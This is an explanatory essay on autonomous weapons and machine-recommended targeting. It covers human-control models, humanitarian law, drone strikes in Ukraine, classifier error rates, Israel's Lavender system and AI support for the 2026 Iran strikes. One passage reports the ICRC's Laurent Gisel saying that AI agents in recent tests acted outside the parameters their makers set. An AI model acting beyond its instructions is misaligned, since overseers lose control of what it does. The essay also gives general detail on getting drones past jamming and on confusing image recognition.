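# Machines Making Life-and-Death Decisions, and the Case for International Limits

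## What it means for a machine to decide whether a person lives

Automated systems now play a part in life-and-death decisions. Warships carry defences that fire at incoming missiles without a sailor approving each shot, and armies use software that ranks people as possible targets. Automation raises related questions in nuclear warning, medical treatment and policing. The international debate centres on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. United Nations texts call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, and the Turkish outlet Anews reported in November 2026 that they still disagree over whether new rules should be legally binding.

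Saying that a machine "decides" can mislead. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack. Yet Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP in an interview reported in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a machine process ultimately decides who lives and who dies.

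These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. A commander decides to allow force against things of a certain kind, in a certain place, for a certain time. A later step determines that a particular person dies at a particular moment. If a system's output determines this, either because a rule gives the output effect or because nobody overrides it in practice, people have delegated the decision, even if the system understands nothing. *Warfare* (2026), an entry in a reference work, likewise treats today's weapons as an operator's tools, although the operator's order may now consist of switching on a device that selects the targets.

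### The steps, and where the person stands

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". We can divide it into six steps. On a ship under missile attack, a radar first detects an object. Software identifies it by comparing features such as its speed and direction with those of a missile. The system then selects this object as the target from everything in view. Someone authorises the use of force, and the gun fires. Someone or something may also stop the process by holding fire, breaking off the attack or shutting the weapon down.

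Automating some of these steps matters much less than automating others. The ICRC's definition covers only selecting a target and applying force to it, so it excludes a drone that steers itself or locks on to a target a person has already picked.

Specialists describe the human role in terms of a decision-making "loop." A person is in the loop when each strike needs their approval, on the loop when they supervise and can interrupt, and out of the loop when nobody intervenes after activation.

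| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Who authorises the strike | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human approves each action | A person, or software whose proposal a person must accept | A person, strike by strike | The person, by refusing |
| A human supervises | The system | A person, in general terms, at activation | The person, if there is time |
| No human intervenes after activation | The system | A person, in general terms, at activation | Only a built-in limit, such as a self-deactivation timer |

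In the lower two rows, a person still gives authorisation, but earlier and in general terms, before anyone knows whom it will cover. The ICRC (2026) writes that the user of such a weapon "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck".

The lower two rows differ only in their last column, and the difference can be small. The US definition that Brookings reproduces in a glossary counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, because the operator can override them but need not approve anything. *Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within an area. Its commander can switch it off, but the gun still selects and attacks by itself, and the entry concludes that supervised and unsupervised systems differ in degree. It adds that such guns, as well as the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome air defences, often work in conditions where a person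 can monitor and react far less well than the machine. An operator's power to stop a weapon is of little use without enough time and information to use it.

The hardware does not determine how much control a person has, either. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person watches. But *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, discusses a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, according to which the operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack. The Altius is therefore in the top row of the table only because of procedure, and its engineering would allow the middle row. A change of orders could move it there without any change visible from outside.

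The terms are also used inconsistently. Just Security applies the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" to weapons with a human in the loop, whereas *Warfare* applies it to weapons with a human on the loop. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined Pentagon policy in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations called this standard deliberately vague in 2016, explaining that the right level changes with the environment.

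Much of the argument therefore concerns the broader idea of human control, meaning the ability of a responsible person to understand, limit and stop what a system does. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, also require that responsibility for the outcome remain traceable to someone. People disagree about how much control is enough and when a person must exercise it. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the strict view that human input at earlier stages, such as design and planning, cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. On that view, human control is incomplete if nobody can follow what happens after the weapon is activated, even if the activation was carefully planned.

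### How the decision passes to a machine

The most visible way machines come to make these decisions is by explicit design. Gisel told AFP that when a ship faces a missile at very high speed, the crew oversees the defensive system but does not approve each strike. People chose this arrangement because approval would come too late. Gisel considers the risks relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with identifiable signatures.

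A decision can also pass to a machine while the rules still assign it to a person, if that person's review becomes empty. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that uses patterns such as phone contacts and changes of address to give individuals a risk score, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal action, which would make Lavender a decision-support system, software that makes recommendations and leaves the choice to a person. But if the operator accepts each name without enough independent checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, the score determines who dies even though a person formally approves the action.

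Wood and colleagues think the problem of people offloading decisions may be less serious with autonomous weapons than with software that recommends targets, although the weapons usually cause more alarm. Their view has some merit. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon can hardly avoid knowing that the system will choose the target, whereas an official who approves a list of targets may sincerely believe that he or she made the choice. That belief makes empty review harder to detect, and harder to write a rule against, than a weapon with no approval step.

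Finally, a system may act outside its instructions, in which case nobody has handed the decision over. For example, a supervised gun might fire on a friendly aircraft because of a coding error. The US directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, aims to reduce failures that could lead to such "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported when the directive appeared that its list of causes included malfunctions, coding errors, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks. Human Rights Watch (2023) found a similar list in the 2023 revision.

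More capable software could also act outside the parameters its makers set. In Știrile ProTV's account of his interview, *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern*, Gisel notes that AI agents did this in recent tests, and asks his audience to imagine the risk if such agents became part of a weapon. His warning draws on software tests, and he does not report a weapon that has behaved this way.

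A system can follow its instructions and still produce a terrible result. A mine that kills a farmer has worked exactly as its makers built it to, and the fault lies in the instruction. If a weapon keeps learning after activation, it is harder to tell whether it has followed its instructions, because its makers never wrote down the rule it finally acts on.

### Autonomy is not the same thing as AI

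The mine also shows why autonomy and artificial intelligence need separate treatment. Weight on a pressure plate sets off the charge, with no software, no learning and no human choice of victim. The ICRC counts such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and says that autonomous weapons in general "may, but need not" rely on AI. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), however, excluded mines. The exclusion reflects a choice about what the policy should govern, because a mine triggered by a passer-by fits the words "select and engage" about as well as a sentry gun does.

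Conversely, a weapon can contain a great deal of AI but have little autonomy over the use of force. The Altius uses an AI platform to recognise and track targets, but Anduril says it needs an operator's consent before it attacks. Many military drones have no autonomy over force at all, because a remote pilot picks the target and fires.

Liu and Xu reserve "autonomy" for AI-driven systems and call rule-following machines "automation", which would include the mine. The functional usage is better for discussing who decides, since the victim's position is the same whether a spring or a neural network closed the circuit. Wood and colleagues want the debate to avoid the term "AI" wherever possible, so that people argue about particular systems. Their advice fits this subject well, because a ban on "AI weapons" would cover a drone that needs approval for every strike but not the mine.

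AI can widen the range of targets a weapon may attack and the area it may search, and it can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict. The ICRC argues that a commander cannot reasonably foresee the effects of a weapon whose functioning can change after an attack has begun, and that such a weapon would probably be unlawful for that reason alone.

### What the law of war asks

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. Its rules on attacks show what a decision to kill in war is supposed to involve.

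The principle of distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or at fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC points out that a soldier bending to lay down his rifle and raise his hands could produce sensor readings similar to those of a soldier about to shoulder his rifle and fire. Killing the first soldier is a crime, but killing the second is lawful. No gesture of surrender is legally recognized everywhere. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others as a request to talk. A person interprets the gesture from its context, and the soldier's legal status can change within seconds.

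Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, against enemy radars during a raid on an air-defence system. The ICRC accepts that the commander may judge the advantage of destroying each radar in light of the whole raid. The expected civilian harm depends on where the radar is and who is nearby when the munition strikes; Gisel mentions radars on infrastructure that civilians also use. Once the raid is over, destroying an identical radar might bring little advantage, so the same number of civilian deaths could be excessive. A sensor could not measure the advantage or the harm from the radar alone, because both depend on the circumstances of the attack.

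The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, minimise civilian harm and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed. For example, a commander might release a weapon against utility trucks that the enemy army has requisitioned to carry troops to the front. Before the weapon arrives, the trucks return to civilian use and fill with fleeing families. If the commander learns of this and can recall the weapon, the law requires the commander to do so. The ICRC's view is that the commander may also have broken the rule by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall, if another available weapon would have worked and left time to intervene.

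The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, the last moment at which a human can assess it. The user must therefore be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. This is more realistic when the area is small, the time is short and the targets are stable. The ICRC therefore has relatively few concerns about a ship's missile defence, since an incoming missile is military by nature and cannot surrender.

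The argument rests on two claims. The first, which is partly empirical, is that software cannot read context well enough. *Warfare* records disagreement over whether machines could meet the standard, now or later. The second is that the law places its duties on people, who must make the assessment themselves and answer for it. Better sensors could weaken the first claim but not the second, though states could still contest the second. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, and that states disagree about which limits existing law already contains.

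Several questions follow. Which weapons already select and attack targets without human approval, and what are they used against? If a person signs off on a machine's recommendation, has that person made a decision? How much of the process leading to a nuclear launch, or to a life-or-death medical or police decision, have people automated, and would more capable AI lead them to automate more? Is it morally wrong to let a machine decide whether a person lives, even when it makes fewer mistakes than a person would? If limits are justified, rival states need a reason to keep them and a way to check on one another, and both affect how far their existing commitments can be relied on.

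## How weapons select and attack targets without human approval

The best-established autonomous weapons are defences that shoot down missiles. Evidence of autonomous attacks on people and objects on the ground is newer, comes mostly from the war in Ukraine, and varies widely in quality.

### One attack, from launch to impact

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe, based on the wreckage, that nobody was piloting the drone and that its software picked the final target.

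By that account, the attack began well before launch, when developers set the target profile, which describes what the weapon may attack. For a camera-guided drone, the profile is a list of categories. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that developers typically train the software on thousands of images until it recognises broad classes such as "military truck", "person" or fuel storage tanks. Ukrainian experts who read the code in the recovered drones say it showed which kinds of object the software would attack.

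The operators then programmed the petrol station as the destination and launched the drone. They would learn nothing more after that. They knew the place, the categories, the size of the warhead and roughly when the drone would arrive, but not which object the software would pick or who would be standing beside it.

The drone flew with a camera but no antenna. It could hold its course by comparing its camera images with terrain images stored in its memory. It sent no pictures back, so the operators could not tell whether it had strayed or whether people had gathered at the pumps.

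Near the destination, this kind of software looks for shapes that fit its categories, a step called classification. It typically gives each candidate a score, perhaps 0.9 for "fuel tank", and the weapon attacks only if the score passes a confidence threshold that people set in advance. A higher threshold reduces attacks on things that merely look like targets, but it also makes the weapon ignore more real ones. An operator may know the threshold and the test results, but without a communications link cannot see the score of the object the drone is about to hit. A score of 0.9 means that the image closely resembles the training images, not necessarily that the software has a 90% chance of being right. The score is less reliable if the training images came from a different place.

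Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and detonated near people sheltering below. It never reached its target, which was probably a propane tank. The three people died because of a flying error, not because the software had selected them. A pilot watching the video might have pulled up in time, but might also have hit the wall.

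The remaining step is aborting the attack, which an operator can do over a working link. A drone without an antenna can abort only if its makers built in a limit, such as a timer, a boundary, or an instruction to land in open ground when nothing passes the threshold. If the Russian operators had learnt after launch that people were sheltering there, they could not have stopped the attack.

### Missile defences, loitering munitions and target lock

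A missile defence system follows the same steps, but recognising targets is much easier because few civilian objects move like a rocket. The crew can watch the same airspace on its own screens but has no time to investigate each object. Its main job is therefore to decide beforehand when to switch the system on and to keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the way.

Loitering munitions pose a different difficulty because the operator's knowledge of the area becomes more outdated the longer the weapon circles. Some models send back video and attack only after a person approves. Russia's V2U apparently does not need this approval. Ukrainian military intelligence says that an onboard computer lets it fly and select targets autonomously, and Tom's Hardware dates its combat use to February 2025.

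The third kind is now common in Ukraine. A person finds the target through the drone's camera and marks it, and software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the radio link fails. Soldiers call this "target lock". UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment. He said that operators often lose the signal before impact. Causes include Russian jamming and the drone's own dive, which can break its connection to a satellite. The operator of such a drone knows the particular target, which the operators of the V2U may not, but does not know what happens after the video cuts out. For instance, a civilian car may have pulled alongside, or the software may have switched from the marked truck to a similar one.

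Target lock, in which a person ordinarily detects the target, falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the step from target lock to an autonomous weapon is small. In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Six companies passed.

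In a statement carried by LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), the ministry says that a human makes the decision on use. That could mean that a person chooses each vehicle, or only that a person decides to send the drone. In the second case, the drone could still be an autonomous weapon.

### Jamming, speed and numbers

Jamming is the most immediate reason for putting this software on board. A remotely piloted drone depends on two radio links, one carrying commands out and one carrying video back, and an enemy who jams either can defeat it. Onboard software removes that dependence. Stored terrain images remove the dependence on satellite navigation, which Ukrainian jamming had made unreliable for Russian weapons. A drone that transmits nothing also gives the defender no signal to detect. Ukrainian air defence picked up no radio traffic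 from the group of about six drones that included the one in the July strike.

How much autonomy a drone needs under jamming depends on where it loses its link to the operator. If the link fails in the last few hundred metres, target lock is enough, since the operator has already seen and marked the target. If it fails ten kilometres out, no operator will see the target, and the army must either send the drone to fixed coordinates or let software choose. As jamming improves, people must therefore make their last decision earlier, closer to launch, whether or not anyone intended this.

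Speed matters most in defence. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which chase Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones, increasingly finish the pursuit themselves after an operator has locked on. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) attributes this to bad weather, jamming and human error. A person still chooses which Shahed to attack.

Ukraine has a smaller army than Russia and hopes to cut the decisions each operator must make, so that one person could run many drones. One person cannot study twenty video feeds at once, so approval of each strike becomes the bottleneck. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues accept this consequence and argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that as machines gain autonomy, the human role should move from control to command, in which a commander states the purpose, sets the acceptable risk and leaves execution to subordinates. Western armies already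 treat junior officers this way, but a junior officer can notice that an order no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that several principles of this style of command apply to machines only in some contexts.

The parts are also cheap. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones were Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which start at $249 and which Nvidia describes as consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that buyers can get them through resale markets. Much of the progress comes from civilian work, since self-driving cars and armed drones use very similar computer vision with different training data.

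### Confirmed attacks and claims

Nobody seriously disputes that target lock is in use. Ukraine's defense ministry counts more than 200 companies making AI drones and more than 70 types of AI or computer-vision system in use against enemy targets. It reports that hits with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* repeats that figure on the ministry's authority. The ministry's announcement gives no starting number. More importantly, the count includes every kind of AI guidance, so it doesn't show how often software chose the target.

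News reports also fail to distinguish clearly between target lock and autonomous selection. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), relaying another New York Times article, describes drones that target and attack independently in the final stage, which could mean either. Firstpost relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position and decided among themselves when to strike, though a person may well have chosen the position.

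Ukraine said that during Operation Spider's Web, its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and armed or triggered their warheads automatically when they detected targets. Planners had chosen the bases and routes, and parked aircraft are stationary and among the easiest military targets to recognise.

The July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia is the best-evidenced case of a drone choosing its own target on the ground and killing people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told the New York Times that it was the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The missing antenna and the radio silence show that no pilot was steering, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be silent. The main evidence that the drone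 selected its own target is the code and its list of target types, which comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. Reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. The New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. That drone hit a wall first, so its intended target is also an inference. The drone probably did choose its own target, but no neutral body has confirmed this.

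Investigators could read the code only because the module was unencrypted. Encryption would have hidden most of this evidence, and the next version may well be encrypted.

The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case is much weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist that a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had tested ten quadcopters in a "Terminator mode" in 2024. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. Nobody had a video feed, and there is no recording of the attacks. The unit later sent piloted drones to the area and inferred from what they found that the quadcopters had killed a couple of soldiers and hit a truck. Kokhanovskyy did not supervise the test, and he said his side never adopted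 the method more widely.

Gerald Mako adds in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Kyiv had not confirmed the test and was unlikely to. Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces had been testing such systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. There are no reports of deaths from those tests. Mako also points out that a weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks easier to deny. The lack of records also makes boasts about such weapons harder to check.

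CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration, and Zhluktenko said the systems now on the battlefield keep a human largely in the loop.

### Why a good classifier can be mostly wrong

Suppose a weapon's sensors pass over 10,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets. Its classifier flags 95% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will flag about 48 lawful targets (0.95 × 50 = 47.5) and about 100 other objects (0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5). If the weapon attacked one flagged object at random, there would be about a two-in-three chance that the object was not a lawful target.

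The classifier has not malfunctioned. There are simply so many other objects that 1% of them outnumbers nearly all of the targets. With the classifier unchanged, the result depends on how common lawful targets are:

| Lawful targets among 10,000 objects | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
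| 50 | about 47 | about 100 | 32% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

A warship under attack on an empty sea is near the top of the table, because a large share of the fast objects coming towards it are missiles. A weapon searching a city for a few military vehicles among thousands of vans, sheds and buses is near the bottom. An accuracy figure from a test range is therefore of little use unless we know what else will be in the weapon's view.

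Raising the confidence threshold increases the share of flags that are correct, but the classifier misses more targets. Suppose a stricter setting finds only 80% of the lawful targets and wrongly flags 0.2% of the other objects. With 50 targets among 10,000 objects, the classifier makes about 40 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, so two-thirds of its flags are correct and ten targets escape. To make nine in ten flags correct while still finding 95% of the targets, the designers would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from one in 100 non-targets to about one in 1,900.

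People can also change the odds by limiting where the weapon searches. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that used a human-drawn map when it chose and hit a target. If a map confines the search to ground that holds mostly enemy vehicles, the odds for the same classifier are those several rows higher in the table.

Not every wrong flag would mean a dead civilian, since some would be rocks or wrecks. But the example also understates the risk, because it assumes a classifier that sorts objects into lawful and unlawful targets, and real classifiers sort them by type. Software could recognise propane tanks without a single error and still send a drone into a petrol station that serves only civilians. The error would be in the target profile, so better recognition would not fix it.

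### Changed surroundings, deception and surrender

A measured error rate applies only to conditions like those of the test. A classifier learns whatever patterns distinguish the categories in its training images, and these may include the season, the camera angle or the ground on which tanks usually stood. Snow, smoke or a new paint scheme can then raise the error rate without any warning to the operator. Collapsed buildings and burned fields also change the landmarks that a drone uses to navigate.

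Testing can catch some of this, if the tests are demanding enough. The Ukrainian trial in September used one scenario and required two hits in at most three attempts. A drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The published criteria also counted only hits on the target vehicle and did not cover whether a drone would refrain from attacking a bus.

The side under attack can deliberately cause recognition errors. In Zaporizhzhia, people have put up roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheeting protects civilians, provided the drone does not then select something else nearby. Armies can use the same method to hide vehicles or build decoys. If they disguise military trucks as civilian ones, the attacker will be tempted to widen the target profile, which would then include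 real civilian trucks.

Surrender is a harder problem because a soldier who raises his hands to surrender may no longer be attacked but still belongs to the category "person". Developers could add a category for surrendering people, but they would need examples of many gestures, in poor light and from above, and the enemy would have a reason to fake them. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he saw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, only drones, until he surrendered. A soldier in that position may have only a drone's camera to surrender to, and somebody may see him if the drone has a link. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drones in the 2024 test, "Everything it sees will be killed."

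### The military case for autonomy

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could spare civilians as well as soldiers. Their simplest argument is that these weapons are more accurate. A jammed drone without its own guidance comes down wherever it was heading, whereas one with target lock continues to the vehicle its operator marked. An army that can rely on one small warhead to hit the right truck has less reason to shell the whole street. Developers also claim that recognition software can be more precise than a remote pilot in battle.

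Another version compares machines with the soldiers they would replace. Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command said in 2005 that robots do not get hungry or afraid or forget their orders, and predicted that they would do a better job than humans. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, and suggests that a machine might be more transparent. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar ethical argument. But designers would have to build in that transparency. A weapon could record every image and score, but the record is lost if a drone sends nothing back and destroys itself on impact.

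There is little evidence that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians. In Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*, Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, said that munitions using its Hivemind software strike their targets at a rate of 75% or higher in real conflicts. Tseng's company sells the software, and even if the figure is right, it doesn't show what the misses struck or how many bystanders died in the successful attacks. The tenfold rise that Ukraine reports has the same limitation. These figures don't provide a fair test, which would compare civilian deaths per military target destroyed, in similar places, for autonomous weapons, piloted drones and artillery.

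The accuracy argument also supports target lock much better than it supports autonomous selection. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from steering reliably towards something a person has already identified, so an army can have that gain while people still choose the targets. Letting software choose the targets too allows an army to attack beyond the range of its radio links and to use more drones than its operators can direct. Those are real military advantages, but they do not by themselves make civilians safer. To do that, the software would have to choose targets better than the operator it replaces, in crowded places where lawful targets are rare.

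## How human approval of machine-recommended targets can become a formality

The most controversial targeting software used in Gaza and Iran recommends targets but does not fire weapons. The armies that use it say that a person approves every attack, so on paper each death still follows from a human choice. How meaningful that choice is depends largely on what the reviewer can see and how long they have to look.

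### From surveillance data to a target on a screen

Armies collect far more imagery than people can review. One analyst would need 85 years to go through one day's satellite images from the American company Maxar, according to its technology chief. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to use AI for this kind of work. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system works, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

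Maven combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. Computer-vision models search the images for objects they were trained to recognise, and a yellow box marks each possible target on the user's screen. The user can select a target and ask what could strike it. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel before ordering the attack from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those hand-offs wasted time, but each one gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake.

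Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the longer procedure that surrounds the software in the American military. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders. If the database lists a school as a barracks, everyone after the intelligence staff works from that error.

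Lavender, the Israeli system, scores people instead of finding objects. The fullest account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said developers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100. An Israeli intelligence commander's book about a similar "target machine" gives examples of such characteristics, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

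Like a drone's confidence score, the rating measures how closely a person resembles the training examples. One source said that those examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Civilians with similar communication patterns would therefore score higher. Officers also have to choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target.

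### What a reviewer needs

To recognize and reject a bad recommendation, a reviewer needs time, as well as evidence that the system did not use. An officer who sees only the system's own data is likely to miss the error, even with an hour to review it.

An officer who finds an error in a recommended target needs the authority to reject it and must not be penalized for doing so. If the officer has to deliver a certain number of targets by evening, each rejection brings more work or a reprimand, even if the rules allow discretion.

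At UN talks in March 2026, the US delegation wanted to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Both phrases are so general that a government could claim a very brief check satisfied either one.

### Lavender in practice, and the Israeli denial

Before October 2023, according to +972 Magazine's sources, Israeli officers built an individual case against each senior commander they wanted to kill at home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, whatever his rank. Officers could not build individual cases against tens of thousands of people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by the AI system Lavender and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt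 Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the voice, because Hamas's military wing has no women. This check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were cases where a son or brother had the phone.

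By the officers' accounts, most of the conditions for a real check were missing. They had seconds to review each name, and their only new evidence was the person's sex. Sources said the army asked them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. B. recalled that superiors shouted for more targets, and that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days when too few met the usual threshold.

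At its peak, the system reportedly flagged 37,000 people. Working eight hours a day, ten officers could review them all in under three days at the reported 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, they would need about 231 days. If 10% of the flags were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake.

These numbers come from different sources, so the result is only a rough guide. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's practice. The peak of 37,000 depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative at the time, and nobody has shown that 37,000 people went through this review or that the army attacked all of them. The error rate comes from a sample, and if that sample contained 400 people, chance alone means the true number of wrong flags could be between about 2,600 and 4,800. A lower threshold than the one tested would probably increase that number.

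Checking names more carefully would have spared men listed by mistake and their families, but it would not have prevented many of the civilian deaths the sources describe. Even when the system identified a man correctly, his family was at risk because of choices commanders had made. The sources said the army preferred to bomb junior operatives at home, often at night with their families present, and for a time allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one.

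The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026), it says claims that its tools select targets autonomously, or that it uses them unlawfully, are completely false. It says that a trained analyst must always identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander must decide whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. In an earlier statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF describes Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

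Much of the denial concerns what the rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both could be true, because an army can require an independent examination that its officers skip. However, the accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. He said staff ranked the results and set a threshold. His account makes it hard to describe at least one Israeli system as just a database, although he also insisted that people made the final decisions.

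The testimony also has weaknesses, because the sources are anonymous and their accounts are not fully consistent. Some said the sweeping approval came about two weeks into the war and the list later grew to tens of thousands, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. By April 2024, sources said, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for attacks on homes.

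Later work supports the concern about quality but does not settle the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the evidence pointed more to speed than to accuracy, but cautioned that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the IDF's systems.

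### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officials have confirmed that AI helped with the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. In a video that DefenseScoop reported on in March, he said that advanced AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In April he told a Pentagon briefing that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

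Most of what is known about the military use of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, comes from press reports. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that CENTCOM used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Hours earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. The Washington Post, in a report carried by The News International, cited three people familiar with Maven who said the system, with Claude embedded in it, was providing and prioritising targets. The Pentagon did not respond to questions about Maven's role, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment, according to Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*.

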